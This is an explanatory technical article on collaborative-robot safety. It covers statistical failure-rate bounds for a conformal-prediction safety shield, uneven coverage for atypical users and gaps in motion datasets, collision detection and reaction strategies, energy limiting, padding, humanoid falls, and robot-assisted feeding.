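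A factory owner can't tell from a miss rate per forecast how often somebody might get hurt. Safety engineers use PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The standard ISO 13849-1 divides it into performance levels from a, the least strict, to e. Level d means a PFH_D of at least $10^{-7}$ but less than $10^{-6}$, so a robot at the upper end would average one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. A thousand such robots would have one about every six weeks. Level d is the default for a protective stop in the 2025 robot standard, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 renamed PFH_D to PFH, which DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) describes as a change with no technical effect.

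Thumm, Frei and colleagues calculated an hourly figure from three factors:

$$\mathrm{PFH_D} = N_h \cdot P(F) \cdot P(D \mid F)$$

$N_h$ is the number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one check every 4 milliseconds. $F$ is a failed forecast, in which at least one joint leaves its sphere. $D$ is a dangerous failure, in which the robot touches the person during a plan that the shield approved.

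They used Human3.6M, a public collection of motion recordings, to estimate that $P(F)$ is at most 1.3 per cent. To estimate $P(D \mid F)$, they replayed the failed forecasts in simulation, placing the person at random around the robot and starting the robot at a random point in a pick-and-place movement. Of $2.65 \times 10^{11}$ placements, 4 ended in a dangerous failure. At 99.999 per cent confidence, the upper bound on this rate is about $8 \times 10^{-11}$. Multiplying the three factors gives a bound of $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, just within the limit for level d.

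| How the shield bounds the person's position | Median volume per joint (m³) | Joint positions outside their set (%) | Dangerous failures in simulation | Upper bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 model, up to 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for everything | 0.413 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Conformal, separate thresholds | 0.090 | 0.016 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
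| Learned forecast without calibration | 0.011 | 0.68 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main method's median volume is 7.6 times smaller than the ISO 13855 model's. This reduces the radius by only about half, from 55 centimetres to 28, but that still matters a lot at a shared workbench. Without calibration, the bound would allow a dangerous failure every 62 hours, so calibration is clearly worth doing. The single-threshold version has the lowest bound, and its sets are typically smaller than the ISO model's, but its largest sets are about twice the size of the ISO model's.

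### What the bound depends on

The 99.999 per cent confidence applies only to the distribution of people and movements in the test. All the test motions came from one person, so the 265 billion placements contain a few hundred failed forecasts of that person, each replayed some 600 million times. Calibration used half of another person's recordings, and training used five more people. The calibration targeted a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but the rate for the test person was 1.6 in 10,000. One comparison proves little, but a shortfall like this would be expected if the two people were not quite exchangeable, even though they came from the same collection.

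The researchers also removed every test movement faster than 2 metres per second, because the ISO 13855 model assumes that nobody moves faster. This makes the comparison fair, but conformal prediction doesn't need the limit, and the removed movements would include the fastest lunges and startles.

The simulated person was always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. That short exposure affects the bound more than anything about the forecasts. At a failure rate of 1.3 per cent, up to 11,700 of the 900,000 checks in an hour could rely on a failed forecast, and the bound is low because the robot almost never arrives at the wrong place when a forecast fails. If the danger grows in proportion to the time spent in the robot's path, 2.5 minutes per hour would push the bound above $10^{-6}$. For a person in the path for the whole hour, as somebody being fed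 or dressed by a robot might be, the bound would be about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, which is in the range of level a.

The image monitor was nearly perfect at telling the human images from pictures of tigers, and the motion monitor was almost as good at spotting sequences of poses in shuffled order. But together they removed only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts, evidently because most of the failures looked quite normal.

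Thumm, Frei and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires protection against hardware faults, software faults and faults that disable several parts at once, but their system has a single channel with no backup. Many robots use the standard's category 3 design, which the manufacturer Universal Robots describes as two independent channels that monitor each other. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer requires category 3 if the failure rate is below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by a member of the committee. The bound of $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ is more than twice that limit.

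The researchers also ran the system on a real arm with a depth camera. The robot stopped before the operator could reach it in every trial, but they do not report how many trials they ran. Their next steps include a larger and more diverse set of motion data.

### How an average can hide one person

Imagine a robot with 1,000 users who all spend the same amount of time with it. Its forecasts miss one of them 10 per cent of the time and never miss the other 999. The overall miss rate is

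$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 0.10 + \frac{999}{1000}\times 0 = 0.0001$$

so the robot achieves 99.99 per cent coverage exactly as promised. At 25 forecasts per second, it is wrong about that one user two or three times every second.

Hourly failure rates can mislead in the same way. If the average is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour and one user in 1,000 bears all the risk, that user's own rate is $5 \times 10^{-4}$, or one dangerous failure in 2,000 hours, which is roughly one per working year. Engineers usually use PFH_D for components that fail at random. If a robot systematically misjudges a person's movements, its failures are not random, and a second identical channel would make the same mistake.

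Uneven coverage also occurs in practice. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses and found that one version of conformal prediction gave too little coverage to 44 per cent of high-risk subgroups. The same mathematics applies to forecasts of movement.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that the ideal guarantee, one that holds for every individual, has been proved impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. The basic difficulty is that a robot cannot estimate how wrong it might be about a new user if it has no data on anyone similar.

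### Calibrating each group separately

Engineers can provide a guarantee for each of several chosen groups by using group-wise calibration, or Mondrian conformal prediction. They sort the calibration examples into groups, such as wheelchair users and people who walk, and find a separate threshold for each. The proof is the same as before, except that new users only have to be exchangeable with the calibration examples in their own group. If a group has no examples, its prediction set is unlimited and the robot has to stop, which is at least the right response when there is no data on that group.

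Each group needs its own 9,999 examples for a 99.99 per cent guarantee. If engineers recruited people at random and one person in 1,000 belonged to the group, they would need about 10 million examples overall. Recruiting directly from the group would require far fewer. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that, with its method, the error in a group's coverage shrinks with the square root of the average number of examples per group, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

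 The method in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* also handles groups that overlap, which matters because a user may be both a child and autistic.

Testing the result also takes data. To be 95 per cent confident that a group's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent test cases with no misses. Better coverage for the group also requires larger sets, which make a robot stop more often and help more slowly. In the Alzheimer's study, an established method restored the coverage of rare clinical subgroups, but its intervals for them were 1.68 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The study's own method achieved the same coverage with intervals up to 35 per cent narrower.

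Guarantees for separate groups also depend on how the groups are chosen. "People with cerebral palsy" includes some who walk with a slight limp and some who have frequent spasms, so a guarantee that holds on average over that group can still fail for an individual, just as one that holds on average over everyone can. Setting the margin also requires knowing which group a user belongs to, so users may have to disclose a diagnosis to get a safe one.

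### Who is in the motion recordings?

Group-wise calibration is only as good as the recordings it uses, and the large collections mostly show people who are easy to bring into a studio. *Human4K* (2026) contains six million video frames of 11 professional actors and dancers. The shortest performer is 157 centimetres tall, nearly half a metre taller than a typical five-year-old. *Embody 3D* (McLean, Meendering and colleagues, 2025) is much more varied, with 439 participants and 500 hours of movement, including conversations and shared activities in a mock apartment.

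Most collections of human motion data contain no children, according to *Shape-aware Inertial Poser* (2025). One of the exceptions it lists is noisy, and another has only eight children, who walk, run and jump.

Hospitals have recorded far more children than that. *Automatic real-time gait event detection in children using deep neural networks* uses 18,153 trials from patients aged 4 to 19 at a children's hospital, 73 per cent of whom had cerebral palsy. That is enough trials for a 99.99 per cent threshold, but the children were walking about 15 metres in a laboratory. The data also cover only the pelvis and legs, and controlling a robot arm safely at a table requires data on hands.

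Recordings of disabled and older adults have similar gaps. Van Criekinge, Saeys and colleagues (2023), in *A full-body motion capture gait dataset of 138 able-bodied adults*, also recorded 50 stroke survivors, all walking barefoot at their preferred speed. *KinTwin* (2025) uses a broader collection of 467 people, many of whom wore a prosthesis, had effects from a stroke, or used a cane or walker, but they were mostly doing standard clinical mobility tests. *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (2025) found that when older adults make up a reasonable share of a collection, they are usually just walking or standing still.

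*Text to Blind Motion* (2024) goes further outside the laboratory, recording blind pedestrians as they find their way through unfamiliar streets. The paper calls its 3D motion dataset the first to include disabled people's mobility. This overlooks clinical collections such as the one with stroke survivors, but the paper is right that researchers who build general models of movement have rarely used such data.

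When recordings are scarce, researchers can make artificial ones. Existing software is bad at finding the joints of wheelchair users, and *WheelPose* (2024) improved it by training on computer-generated images of them. Calibrating on such images is risky, because the guarantee would then apply to simulated wheelchair users, who are exchangeable with real ones only if the simulation is very good.

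None of the clinical collections was designed to record people being startled, having a spasm or grabbing at a machine. Researchers could ethically record some of this, for instance by filming people who already have frequent spasms as they go about an ordinary day.

### Letting the margin adapt

A robot can also correct its margin as it works. In adaptive conformal prediction, it enlarges the ball after every miss and shrinks it slightly after every success:

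$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \epsilon)$$

Here $q_t$ is the radius at step $t$, $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. With a target miss rate of 1 per cent and $\eta$ at 10 centimetres, the radius grows by 9.9 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 0.1 centimetres after a success. The radius stays within limits because misses stop once the ball contains every position the hand could reach, and they resume if the ball shrinks too far. Over time the increases and decreases must balance, which takes 99 successes for every miss.

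This argument does not assume exchangeability, so the long-run miss rate approaches 1 per cent for any person, even one trying to fool the robot. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover such methods under the name "online conformal prediction". These methods suit a user whose movements are consistently harder to forecast than other people's, because the margin grows within seconds and stays large.

Statistical guarantees protect much less well against a lunge. Suppose a child sits quietly but lunges at the robot once every ten seconds. The robot makes 250 forecasts in that time, and a 1 per cent miss rate allows two or three misses, so it could miss every lunge and still meet its target. It also has to get a forecast wrong before it can learn from the error, and that first error may hurt somebody.

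### Calibrating to one person

If the same person uses a robot every day, engineers can treat that person as a group of one and calibrate the robot to their movements. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns people for whom the robot has no individual data. For example, a family could record a child reaching for toys, flapping their hands and pushing things away. Ninety-nine separate movements are enough for a 99 per cent threshold, and one afternoon might provide them. A 99.99 per cent threshold needs 9,999, which would take months to record, and during that time a young child grows and learns to move differently.

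The exchangeability assumption then has to hold between the child's past and future behaviour. A new medicine, a bad night's sleep or a growth spurt could break it, so the robot would need regular recalibration. It would also have to identify each child to avoid applying one child's margin to another.

A 99 per cent threshold is far too weak to be the only protection, because at 25 forecasts per second it allows a miss every four seconds on average. The robot also needs a worst-case shield, as it does with the adaptive models in the previous section.

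## What should a robot do when contact happens anyway?

A worst-case shield can fail to prevent contact if a person moves faster than its designers assumed or if its sensors lose track of them. Whether the robot can still protect the person depends mostly on timing. The first peak of force comes within a few hundredths of a second, often before the robot has detected the contact. A squeeze lasts until something ends it, so the robot has more time to respond.

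### How long does the robot have?

The spring model that turned force limits into speed limits also gives the timing of an impact. If $s$ is how far the spring is compressed, then from the first touch onwards

$$\mu\,\ddot s = -k s, \qquad s(0) = 0, \qquad \dot s(0) = v$$

The solution is half a cycle of a sine wave, so the contact force is

$$F(t) = k\,s(t) = v\sqrt{k\mu}\;\sin\!\left(t\sqrt{k/\mu}\right)$$

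It peaks after a quarter of a full cycle:

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{k}}$$

The speed $v$ does not appear in this formula, so a slower robot hits more gently but gets no extra time to react. If an arm with a reflected mass of 4 kilograms hits a face, $\mu$ is 2.1 kilograms and the force peaks after about 8 milliseconds. The table gives the times for the same arm hitting other body regions, calculated with the ISO constants.

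| Body region | Time to peak, free to recoil (ms) | Time to peak, trapped (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 4 | 11 |
| Face | 8 | 11 |
| Upper arm | 12 | 18 |
| Chest | 19 | 20 |
| Abdomen | 30 | 31 |

In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) measured how fast a real arm reacts, using the German Aerospace Center (DLR)'s 14-kilogram lightweight arm from the earlier crash tests. Hard blows to the head lasted only 4 to 10 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that even instant detection would not have made these blows less harmful, because the motors cannot reverse in that time.

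They then let the arm hit a person who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. When the arm struck the chest at 0.7 metres per second, it detected the contact after about 14 milliseconds, kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within a tenth of a second. They report that the force would have exceeded 150 newtons without a reaction. When the arm hit an outstretched human arm at 1.5 metres per second, the reaction came too late for the first peak but removed the force that followed.

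This fits the order in the table, since 14 milliseconds falls between the peak times for the upper arm and the chest. But the model overestimates the force on the chest. It predicts more than 190 newtons by the time of detection, so the real contact must have been much softer than ISO's constants imply.

Many robots detect contact more slowly than this one. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023), a robot with several legs joined to one platform took 9 to 58 milliseconds to detect contact with a soft traffic cone. In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015), a heavy wheeled base took 105 milliseconds to detect that it had hit a 13.6-kilogram dummy at 0.22 metres per second.

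A robot's reaction comes too late to prevent injuries from the initial impact, such as broken teeth, so designers have to limit hard blows to the head and hands beforehand through the robot's speed, mass and padding. A reaction can reduce the force that follows, which may squeeze someone, push them over or bend their neck. In one DLR test, the arm pushed a dummy's head at 0.2 metres per second. After a short impact peak, the force in the neck grew steadily as the arm kept moving, unless collision detection was switched on.

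### Detecting a collision from the motors

A robot can detect contact anywhere on its body without touch sensors by checking whether its momentum changes as its motors should make it change. The usual method is the momentum observer, which Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, explain in detail. The robot's momentum is $p = M(q)\dot q$, where $M(q)$ is its mass matrix in posture $q$ and $\dot q$ lists its joint speeds. The observer calculates

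$$r(t) = K_O\left(p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_m - \hat\beta + r\right) ds\right)$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the torque from the motors and $\hat\beta$ is the estimated effect of gravity and of the arm's own motion. Whatever those two cannot explain must come from outside. If the robot's model is exact and friction is negligible, differentiating the equation gives

$$\dot r = K_O\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

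so $r$ follows the true outside torque $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ with a lag of about $1/K_O$. The calculation avoids measuring acceleration, which is usually too noisy to be useful. It also shows roughly where the contact is, because a push on the third link loads the first three joints and none beyond them.

In practice $r$ is never zero, since the model of the arm contains errors and friction changes with temperature. Engineers can run the robot with nothing touching it, record the largest false reading at each joint and set the alarm threshold slightly above it. Suppose the lag is 10 milliseconds and a collision suddenly applies 20 newton-metres to a joint. With a threshold of 10 newton-metres, the alarm comes after 6.9 milliseconds. Halving the threshold cuts this to 2.9 milliseconds but causes more false alarms. A steady squeeze that applies 8 newton-metres would never trigger the alarm at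 the higher threshold.

The DLR team first set the threshold at 10 per cent of each joint's maximum torque. They could halve it by filtering out slow changes, because errors in the arm's model usually change slowly and impacts are fast. But the torque also grows slowly when the arm gradually traps a hand against a table, so a robot with this filter needs a second, unfiltered detector for clamping.

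The observer is also least sensitive near a singularity, such as when the arm is almost straight. Small joint torques then produce a large force at the robot's hand, so a large force on somebody's trapped hand may produce hardly any torque at the joints.

Tactile skins avoid this problem because they measure pressure where it occurs, so they locate the contact directly and don't depend on a model of the arm. However, they add wiring and cost, and a person may hit a tool or a gap that the skin does not cover. Skins also need thresholds. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the robot made its skin less sensitive when the part in contact was slow or light, which avoids unnecessary stops. The slowest reaction took 0.29 seconds, but the slow reactions occurred in weak contacts. When reactions took longer than 0.2 seconds, the estimated force averaged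 60 newtons. These forces are calculated, so an unusually hard or heavy contact could be an exception.

### Stop, retreat or go limp?

Most robots stop when they detect a collision. In *Why robots need reflexes*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, Sami Haddadin calls such reactions "rather mindless" because the robot stays where it is until a person does something. This means a robot that stops while pressing someone's arm against a wall will keep the arm trapped.

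TUM's *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* (2022) shows how much the robot's reaction matters. The researchers compared nine reactions by driving a Panda arm, at up to 0.25 metres per second, into a measuring device that imitated a forehead, a calf muscle and an abdominal muscle. They ran ten trials for each combination of reaction, speed and body part. The table shows five of the reactions for the forehead at the highest speed.

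| Reaction | Peak force (N) | Mean force after half a second (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold position | 150 | 49 |
| Stop, then retreat after 0.1 seconds | 139 | 0.2 |
| Retreat at once | 148 | 0.2 |
| Move in the direction of the push | 142 | 0.1 |
| Go limp, with motors cancelling only gravity | 144 | 1.1 |

The choice of reaction made little difference to the peak force. At 0.15 metres per second the peaks ranged from 74 to 97 newtons, but the reactions probably did not cause the variation. Stopping gave a peak of 96 newtons, and stopping before a retreat gave 76. These two reactions are identical for the first tenth of a second, and the peak against such a hard target has passed by then, so something in the setup must have changed between the tests.

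After the force peaks, a robot that stops and holds its position keeps pressing with about 50 newtons, because it has already moved past the point where contact began. This is below ISO's limit for the face, but the force doesn't end by itself, and a child pinned by it may panic.

The robot's own force readings were also too low. For forehead impacts at top speed, it estimated peaks of 71 to 77 newtons, about half of what the device measured. Smoothing a signal flattens short peaks, which may explain the gap. An operator who reads the robot's log after an accident could therefore badly underestimate how hard someone was hit.

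If a robot traps part of someone's body, it should back off rather than just stop. Going limp lets a strong, alert adult push the arm away, but a toddler or someone who has fainted may not be able to, so for them the robot should actively retreat. The safest direction is usually back the way it came, because that space was empty a moment ago. A few centimetres are enough to release most people, and the Munich robot retreated by 5 or 9 cm, depending on the method. A longer retreat makes the arm more likely to hit someone else.

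Haddadin and colleagues compared the robot reactions they had designed at 0.4 metres per second and recommended moving away quickly, then going limp. Going limp straight away let the robot arm drift further, while backing off quickly ended the contact soonest. But the test apparatus, a sprung sled that imitated a human arm, then bounced back into the robot. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 5.6-kilogram buckets hanging from the ceiling also sometimes swung back into the robot after it hit them. A struck arm or head can swing back too, so the robot needs to be limp or out of the way by then.

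A robot that moves in the direction of the outside force will move away when a child pushes it, but if the child grabs it and pulls it towards their face, it will follow. A robot that retreats while a child is hanging on to it will drag the child along. Going limp is probably better in both cases, but the robot must know the weight of whatever it is carrying to cancel gravity correctly. Otherwise, the arm will sink.

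The DLR arm distinguished wanted from unwanted contact by force alone. A light push slowed it down, and a firmer one moved it backwards along its path. Above a set force limit, it treated the contact as a collision and went limp. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, develops a more elaborate framework for matching the reaction to the type of collision. Any such scheme can misclassify contact from people who move atypically, since a friendly pat from someone who controls their strength poorly may be harder than many accidental collisions. It is therefore sensible to choose reactions that do little harm when the robot has misclassified the contact.

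### Yielding without detecting anything

Impedance control makes a robot yield to force like a chosen mass, spring and damper. It works from the first instant of contact, with no threshold to cross. Haddadin, Parusel and colleagues, in *Safe Acting and Manipulation in Human Environments*, credit it to Neville Hogan and write the behaviour as

$$F_{\text{ext}} = M(\ddot x - \ddot x_d) + D(\dot x - \dot x_d) + K(x - x_d)$$

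where $x$ is the position of the robot's hand, $x_d$ is where it is meant to be, and $M$, $D$ and $K$ are the chosen mass, damping and stiffness. Lowering the stiffness from 2,000 to 200 newtons per metre reduces the force on somebody who holds the hand 5 centimetres off its path from 100 newtons to 10.

Lowering the stiffness $K$ hardly changes the first impact. If the 4-kilogram arm hits a face at 1 metre per second, the spring model gives a peak force of nearly 400 newtons. At that moment the arm is less than 2 millimetres behind its intended position, so even the stiffer controller adds only about 3 newtons through its spring. A strong damper might raise the peak by a few per cent. Almost all the force comes from the arm's mass, which $K$ does not affect.

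In principle, the controller can also make the arm behave as if it were lighter by measuring the outside force and helping the arm move with it. This needs fast, accurate measurements, and the DLR team found that it worked little better than letting the arm go limp. They normally leave the arm's natural mass unchanged.

The force of a squeeze depends heavily on both the robot's stiffness and its target position $x_d$. If a hand blocks the robot while its target keeps moving at 0.1 metres per second, the target is 10 centimetres ahead of the robot after one second. The stiff robot then pushes with 200 newtons and the soft one with 20, and both forces keep growing. If the target continues at that speed, the soft robot will also reach 200 newtons after ten seconds.

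Impedance control measures motion and produces force. Admittance control aims at the same behaviour, but it measures force, calculates how the imaginary mass, spring and damper would move, and makes the robot follow that motion. It suits heavy, strongly geared robots that nobody could push by hand. However, the robot can yield only to forces that it measures, and any delay makes it slow to give way. *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction* (Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen, 2018) analyses how force filtering, flexible parts and the speed of the motion controller affect stability. In the sled tests, the robot backed off fastest under admittance control, but some contact force remained after the sled bounced back, which the researchers attributed to delay and friction.

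### Limiting the energy

A robot that yields can still build up energy and release it suddenly. Suppose a child holds the arm still while its target moves 20 centimetres ahead, and the controller's stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre. The controller's imaginary spring stores 40 joules. If the child lets go, a 4-kilogram arm could accelerate to about 4.5 metres per second. That energy is more than 80 times the 0.49 joules that SARA shield allows for a blunt blow to the hand.

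This robot may well be passive, a property that engineers sometimes confuse with safety. A passive system can never give out more energy than it started with plus what others put into it:

$$\int_0^t F_{\text{out}}\,v\,ds \;\le\; E(0)$$

The integral is the net energy the robot has delivered to its surroundings, and $E(0)$ is the energy it stored at the start. Passivity is useful because two passive systems remain stable when connected, so the designer doesn't need an exact model of the person. But as Zanella and colleagues stress, $E(0)$ can be any finite number. A robot that stores a large amount of energy and delivers it all in a few milliseconds is dangerous even though it is passive.

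Energy tanks make the stored amount explicit. The tank is an account in software, and the controller has to withdraw from it whatever energy it puts into the robot's motion. When the balance reaches a minimum $\varepsilon$, the controller may not add any more. If $T(0)$ is the opening balance and $H(0)$ the robot's initial kinetic energy, its kinetic energy can never exceed

$$\bar H = T(0) - \varepsilon + H(0)$$

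Many designers start the energy tank with a generous amount so that the robot never runs out of energy in the middle of a task. Zanella and colleagues object that the tank then does little beyond letting its designers prove passivity. For safety, the initial amount of energy has to be based on what the person can tolerate.

The formula also assumes that nobody pushes the robot. If a child shoves the arm in the direction it is already moving, the shove adds energy that the formula leaves out. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) accounts for this by tracking the energy that people add or remove. It also changes $\varepsilon$, and therefore the limit, during a task, for example when a face comes closer than a hand.

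A limit on kinetic energy alone does not cover clamping. A robot pressing somebody against a wall is barely moving, so its kinetic energy is close to zero. *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction* (2022) traces energy from the controller's spring to the arm's motion and then, in a collision, to the person. During clamping, the arm stands still and the spring keeps storing energy as the target position moves away.

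Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021), in *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, use an energy budget to deal with both dangers. If the budget $E$ covers the energy in the controller's spring as well as the energy of motion, it also caps the squeezing force. A spring of stiffness $K$ that holds energy $E$ pushes with

$$F = \sqrt{2KE}$$

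With an energy budget of 0.49 joules and a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force cannot exceed 44 newtons, however far the target moves ahead. Energy is also "coordinate invariant", meaning it has the same value whether engineers calculate it from the joints or from the hand.

In experiments by Lachner and colleagues, the arm gave way during contact and then resumed its path by itself. They say that engineers need to set only one safety value, the energy budget, which would make installation much faster. That value still has to suit the person, and nobody knows what it should be for children. Because the arm resumes automatically, it will push again if the person is still in the way, although the budget keeps each push weak.

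Two robots can deliver the same energy at very different rates, so Zanella and colleagues argue that designers should limit power as well as energy. One approach they describe lowers the controller's stiffness to limit energy and raises its damping to limit power. Another puts a valve on the energy tank. A recent version of the tank can strictly limit either energy or power, but not both at once.

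### Making the first blow lighter

Since no reaction is fast enough for a blow to the face, the robot has to be light or slow enough before it lands. The mass that counts is the reflected mass, which for a blow in direction $u$ is

$$m_u(q) = \left(u^{\top} J(q)\,M^{-1}(q)\,J^{\top}(q)\,u\right)^{-1}$$

where $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the point of contact. A single rod swinging about one end shows how it behaves. If the rod weighs 6 kilograms, its reflected mass is 2 kilograms at the tip and 8 kilograms halfway along. The middle moves at half the speed of the tip, so the kinetic energy is the same at both points.

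Reflected mass also depends on the direction of the collision. A straight arm is easy to push sideways, but its joints can hardly give way when it is pushed lengthwise, so its reflected mass in that direction is very large. An arm with seven joints can keep its hand in one place while moving its elbow, so it can move into a posture with less reflected mass in the direction of a likely collision. But by the ISO formula, halving the reflected mass from 4 to 2 kilograms raises the permitted speed against a face only from 0.16 to 0.20 metres per second.

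Haddadin and other researchers at DLR built this calculation into a controller called the safe motion unit. It uses data from drop tests on pig tissue. For each shape of object, the tests give a curve showing the highest speed at which a given mass causes no more than a chosen level of injury. As the robot moves, the unit calculates the reflected mass in the direction of travel, reads the permitted speed from the curve for the most dangerous shape on that part of the robot, and slows the movement if necessary. An arm with a blunt cover can therefore move faster than the same arm with a screwdriver. Because the curves are based on injury rather than pain, a permitted blow may still hurt. For a child, the curves are only as reliable as the tissue experiments they come from.

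Padding helps with both force and timing. A pad and the tissue behind it act as two springs in a row:

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k_{\text{tissue}}} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{pad}}}$$

A pad with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre reduces the combined stiffness against a face from 75 to about 9. The peak force falls by two-thirds, and the permitted speed for the 4-kilogram arm rises from 0.16 to 0.48 metres per second. The force takes 24 milliseconds to peak instead of 8, which is long enough for a fast robot to begin reacting. At 1 metre per second the pad compresses by about 14 millimetres, so a thinner one would flatten fully and stop cushioning the impact. Padding does not reduce the force of a sustained squeeze, but it spreads that force over more skin.

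Light links reduce the mass directly. The DLR arm uses carbon fibre and can lift roughly its own weight. But the motors add more mass than their size suggests, because a gearbox multiplies a rotor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kilogram square metres has an effective inertia of 1 kilogram square metre at the joint, equivalent to 4 kilograms at the end of a half-metre link.

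An elastic joint has a spring between the gearbox and the link. In an impact that lasts a few milliseconds, the spring barely deflects, so most of the rotor's inertia doesn't contribute to the collision. Variable-stiffness joints can also stiffen the spring for precise work and soften it near people. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger point out that the two papers that misread the units of the Head Injury Criterion also introduced new elastic joint designs. The error therefore probably exaggerated the need for soft joints. The DLR arm's gears and torque sensors already make its joints somewhat elastic, so softer springs might add little protection in a hard impact.

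Springs also add a danger because they store energy. If somebody bends a joint with a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian by 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, the spring stores 9 joules. Released into a 4-kilogram link, that energy can add 2.1 metres per second to whatever speed the motor provides. Cutting the power removes a spring simulated by the controller, but a physical spring keeps its energy until something releases it. An elastic arm therefore needs brakes or damping that still work without power.

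### Robots that can fall on people

A robot arm on a bench can reasonably go limp on contact, but a humanoid that goes limp collapses. Haddadin and colleagues wrote in their 2017 survey that collision handling for humanoids needed more work because these robots have no fixed base. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin add in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* (2017) that the reaction must be designed to keep the robot stable, which requires accurate information about the location and force of the contact.

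Cutting a humanoid robot's power to stop a gentle push by its hand could cause a much worse collision, because the robot could fall. A 35-kilogram humanoid 1.2 metres tall, modelled roughly as a stiff, uniform rod tipping over from a lean of 5 degrees, hits the floor after about a second. Its head is moving at about 4.2 metres per second when it has dropped to half its original height, and at nearly 6 when it hits the floor. The fall releases about 200 joules.

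A child can push hard enough to start such a fall. If the edge of the robot's foot is 10 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, a steady push of 34 newtons at a height of 1 metre will tip it over unless it leans into the push or takes a step. The robot also pushes itself backwards when it presses on somebody, so a collision can unbalance it even if the person does nothing.

The best reaction is probably for the arms to go limp or let go while the legs stay powered and keep the robot upright. This frees anyone the robot has grabbed without dropping it on them. Taking a step to recover balance is riskier, because a small child may be standing where the foot comes down. If no one is touching the robot, it can squat before cutting the power, so it has less far to fall.

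A falling robot may have a second to react, far longer than the 8 milliseconds available in a blow to the face. A working robot could use that time to bend its knees, pull in its arms and turn its fall away from people, but one whose balance controller or legs have failed may not be able to. At public shows, operators should therefore use a safety line or keep spectators further away than the robot is tall, with extra room for people stepping forward and for the robot stumbling.

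## What if the robot must keep touching a person who suddenly moves?

A robot that feeds, dresses, washes or massages a person, or moves a patient's limb, has to touch the person to do its job, so distance rules do not help. An immediate stop may not help either, because a robot arm that stops and holds its position becomes a fixed object in contact with the person. If a person's head jerks 3 centimetres onto a fork, and the robot arm holding the fork acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the tips of the fork push into the mouth with a force of 60 newtons. A person's arm caught in a sleeve pulls against the gripper that holds the cloth. A leg that goes into spasm inside a powered brace pulls against motors that hold the knee still, and the skin, joints and bones take the load.

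### Feeding

Some people who need help with eating cannot lean forward to take a bite, so a robot has to put the food inside their mouth. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that responds to sudden head movements as a careful caregiver would. It pulls the utensil back if the person's head jerks forward during the approach, but lets the utensil move with the head if it is already in the mouth.

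The utensil hides part of the mouth from any single camera, so the robot has one camera above the utensil and one below. Software fits a three-dimensional model of the head to both images 5 to 10 times a second. In tests on two people's images with an artificial utensil added, the software's typical error was 3.7 millimetres, compared with 83 for the better of two earlier feeding systems. A force sensor measures pushes on the utensil. The robot switches between a controller that moves the food towards a goal and a much softer one that minimises the contact force.

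The researchers first tested the approach to the mouth with 15 volunteers who had no mobility limitations. An occupational therapist taught them to imitate a sudden forward spasm. A robot that had located the mouth only once kept moving towards the volunteer, whereas the robot that tracked the mouth withdrew as soon as it detected the movement. Tracking probably helps less in the last few centimetres, because a head moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 5 to 10 centimetres between camera updates.

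The researchers also compared four versions of the robot for contact inside the mouth. Fourteen other volunteers without mobility limitations acted as someone who has spasms and can only bite on the right side. In one feeding they guided the food to the right with their tongue, and in the next they imitated a spasm when the robot said "impulse".

| What the robot distinguishes | What it does during a spasm | Result |
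|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every contact counts as a bite | Withdraws from the mouth | Least satisfying |
| Bites from all other contact | Keeps moving the food to its goal | Uncomfortable, with much higher peak force |
| Bites, other contact inside the mouth, and accidental contact outside it | Yields | Comfortable, but does not remember where the person wants the food |
| Bites, tongue movements, spasms and accidental contact | Yields | Rated highest |

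The researchers gave every version the true type of contact, so the comparison tests the robot's reactions, not its ability to recognise a spasm.

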